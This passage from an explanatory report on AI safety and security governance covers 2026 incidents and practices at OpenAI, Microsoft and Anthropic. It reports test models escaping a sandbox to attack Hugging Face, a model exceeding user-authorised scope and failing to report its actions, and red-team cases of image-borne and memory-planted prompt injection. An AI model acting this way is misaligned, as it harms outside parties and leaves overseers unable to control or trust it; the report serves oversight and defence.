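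An incident in the summer of 2026 called for work by both the safety and security teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. A safety researcher would ask why the models attacked an outside company, and a security engineer would ask why the test environment let them connect to one. If OpenAI had fixed only the environment, later models might have kept looking for gaps in it. If it had only retrained the models, the original gap would have remained open to later ones.

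OpenAI published its description of sandboxes with restricted connections on 28 May, and the escape happened before the end of July. The description may have been accurate as a general policy, but the escape is a good reason to treat a list of controls as a statement of intent.

In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside computers during one of the company's own cyber tests, OpenAI announced stricter sandboxes for its research systems and tighter limits on what they can connect to and do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A weakness in containment therefore delayed the researchers' own work, whereas few retailers would let a security finding stop their ML team's biggest project of the year.

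Anthropic has a goal that would make the overlap permanent. It wants to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (AI systems as well as staff), and training data that doesn't fit the published principles for its models. An alert about an AI agent copying files at night could mean a stolen account or a misbehaving model, and the analyst on duty would have to work out which before knowing whom to call.

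Anthropic also recommends that the industry adopt controls for the most capable future models that would stop even a chief executive from getting round a developer's internal rules on use. It says it can't promise to follow all such industry recommendations alone.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. In January 2025, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws eight lessons from the team's tests of more than 100 products.

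The red team's job is to discover kinds of failure. Other teams then build tests that count how often each failure happens, and the product's engineers fix the failures. The paper stresses that red teaming differs from benchmarking, because a benchmark can only measure a harm that somebody has already thought of. At the retailer, a red teamer would be the first to try writing instructions on an invoice. Somebody else would turn the idea into the 300-try retest and run it on every new prompt.

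The teams work in a loop. For Microsoft's small Phi-3 language models, the red team attacked a version, and other staff then prepared training data to address the weaknesses the red team had found. They retrained the model, evaluated it and sent it back for another attack. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but can follow the same loop by changing prompts, filters and permissions.

Several of the lessons concern whole systems. Testers should start from what a product can do and where people will use it, because the same model flaw can be harmless in a writing aid and serious in a medical one. Real attackers seldom need advanced mathematics, since simple tricks often work. One of the paper's cases exploited much the same weakness as Kroll's doctored invoice. A model that could read images refused a harmful request in the text box but answered when the testers put the instructions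 in a picture.

The clearest case for shared ownership was a flaw in conventional software. Testers found that an application that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the company's server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach. The remedy is to update and isolate FFmpeg, because training the model wouldn't fix the flaw. A red team made up only of language model specialists might well have missed it.

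The paper's final lesson is that securing AI will never be complete, so defenders should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. That fits David C's view of prompt injection. But the paper is Microsoft's account of its own work, and it doesn't include the share of the red team's findings that product teams fixed. That figure would be useful because Cobalt's numbers suggest that fixing weaknesses is harder than finding them.

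Microsoft has since turned to agents, and in April 2025 its red team published a taxonomy of the ways they can fail. In a worked example, an email planted a false instruction in an assistant's long-term memory, and the assistant later forwarded internal messages to the attacker. In 2026 the company published its research on Semantic Kernel and continued to maintain its bug bar.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a test result changing a product. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before.

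With the right tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the Preparedness Framework, such a model needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI has in the past treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

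The safeguards came from several kinds of specialist. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), they included stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. Isolation and encryption are ordinary security work, but someone who knows the model has to decide what the monitoring should look for. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers before widening access for defenders, a product decision that presumably cost some sales.

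OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. The warning had been hedged, but by the release OpenAI was definite, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on external alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent testing group.

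It is hard to tell from outside how many of the 27 days were due to the test result. The next model is a clearer example of a stopped release. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 29 September, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions. OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the following month.

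Both failures would worry a security team as much as a safety team. If the refund assistant issued refunds beyond its permissions and left them out of its summary, an analyst who relied on that summary would see nothing wrong. The payment tool should therefore write its own log.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is also worth copying, because a model can do worse than its predecessor and still be below every fixed danger threshold. The retailer's release check compares a new prompt with agreed limits, such as 98% of receipts read correctly. It could also stop any prompt that does clearly worse than the live one, even if both pass. Otherwise, a series of small declines could bring performance down to the limits without anyone deciding to allow it.

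Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra release and has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

### David Robinson's criticism

The cancellation suggests that OpenAI's safety staff can stop a launch. Four days after AFP reported the cancellation, one of them resigned publicly and argued that the company was still far too careless.

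David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he led transparency work on the safety team. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he thinks is no longer good enough for such capable models. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little care. As evidence he cited, among other things, OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech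 culture*.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

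OpenAI replied by listing new controls, but Robinson had objected to habits and pace, which new controls may not change. A company can have an advisory group, a board committee and a good framework, and still schedule its launches so tightly that the advisers get two days to read the results. Ren and colleagues heard similar stories in their interviews in China, where testing often began only after developers had finished building.

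The cancelled launch supports OpenAI's case, since a company that cared only about speed would have released the model. Robinson could answer that it fits his description. The company built the model, discovered late that it was worse on two important measures, and had to cancel a launch planned for the next month. That is trial and error with a good final check, which works only for problems the check can detect. The models that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing, before any release decision.

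Robinson's account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, because he wrote 12 launch reports and had an unusually good view of how the company handles bad results. Still, he is one person, and people who resign over a disagreement tend to describe it in strong terms. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors, because the criticism compares AI companies with nuclear plants rather than with each other.

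Changes in staff and structure make OpenAI's arrangements harder to judge. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams hold these responsibilities, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to one team.

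The question of one owner or many also arises inside a single laboratory. Specialists for each risk probably understand it better, and a common manager can settle disputes between them. But a model that looks acceptable to both the cyber lead and the self-improvement lead might still be dangerous if its abilities combine, for instance if it can break into the servers that train its successor. Somebody has to look for such combinations, and Jain would be the obvious person, but she had only just taken over. Gizmodo reported in July that she would be interim head of safety systems after her predecessor, Heidecke, left, and that another OpenAI team, Mission Alignment, had disbanded in February.

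### What outsiders can check

An outsider can confirm that a framework exists, read its change log and check whether a system card appeared at launch. If a named external tester took part, they can also compare the tester's publications with the developer's summary. None of this reveals what the Safety Advisory Group recommended before a launch, or whether OpenAI's leadership overruled it.

Anthropic has made somewhat more commitments in writing. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading public version. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises that its contracts won't stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Robinson's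 essay illustrates why this matters, because most of what the public knows about OpenAI's internal habits comes from people who left.

About once a year, Anthropic will hire an outside firm to check whether it followed its own main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. A Risk Report's reasoning must get a full outside review only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and has major redactions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend looks set to accelerate. A model could therefore be very dangerous in biology without requiring a full review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time.

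When a full review does happen, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewers see nearly everything, have 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their comments may arrive when the model is already in use. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

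GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, sees some value in the reports because they let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even while it carries on. Until February, Anthropic had committed to keeping its own models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment because it feared that a careful company which paused alone would hand the lead to careless ones. The argument is reasonable, but the public now gets a weaker commitment along with the extra information, which may not reassure readers.

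State laws on frontier developers will add some outside checks, including yearly audits in Illinois from 2028. In the meantime, the companies could publish a few numbers that would test Robinson's complaint directly without revealing technical secrets. OpenAI could report how many of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations its leadership rejected, how many launch dates moved because of a test, and how many days passed between the last test result and each release. Anthropic already gives its board a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches, and it could publish the number of reports.
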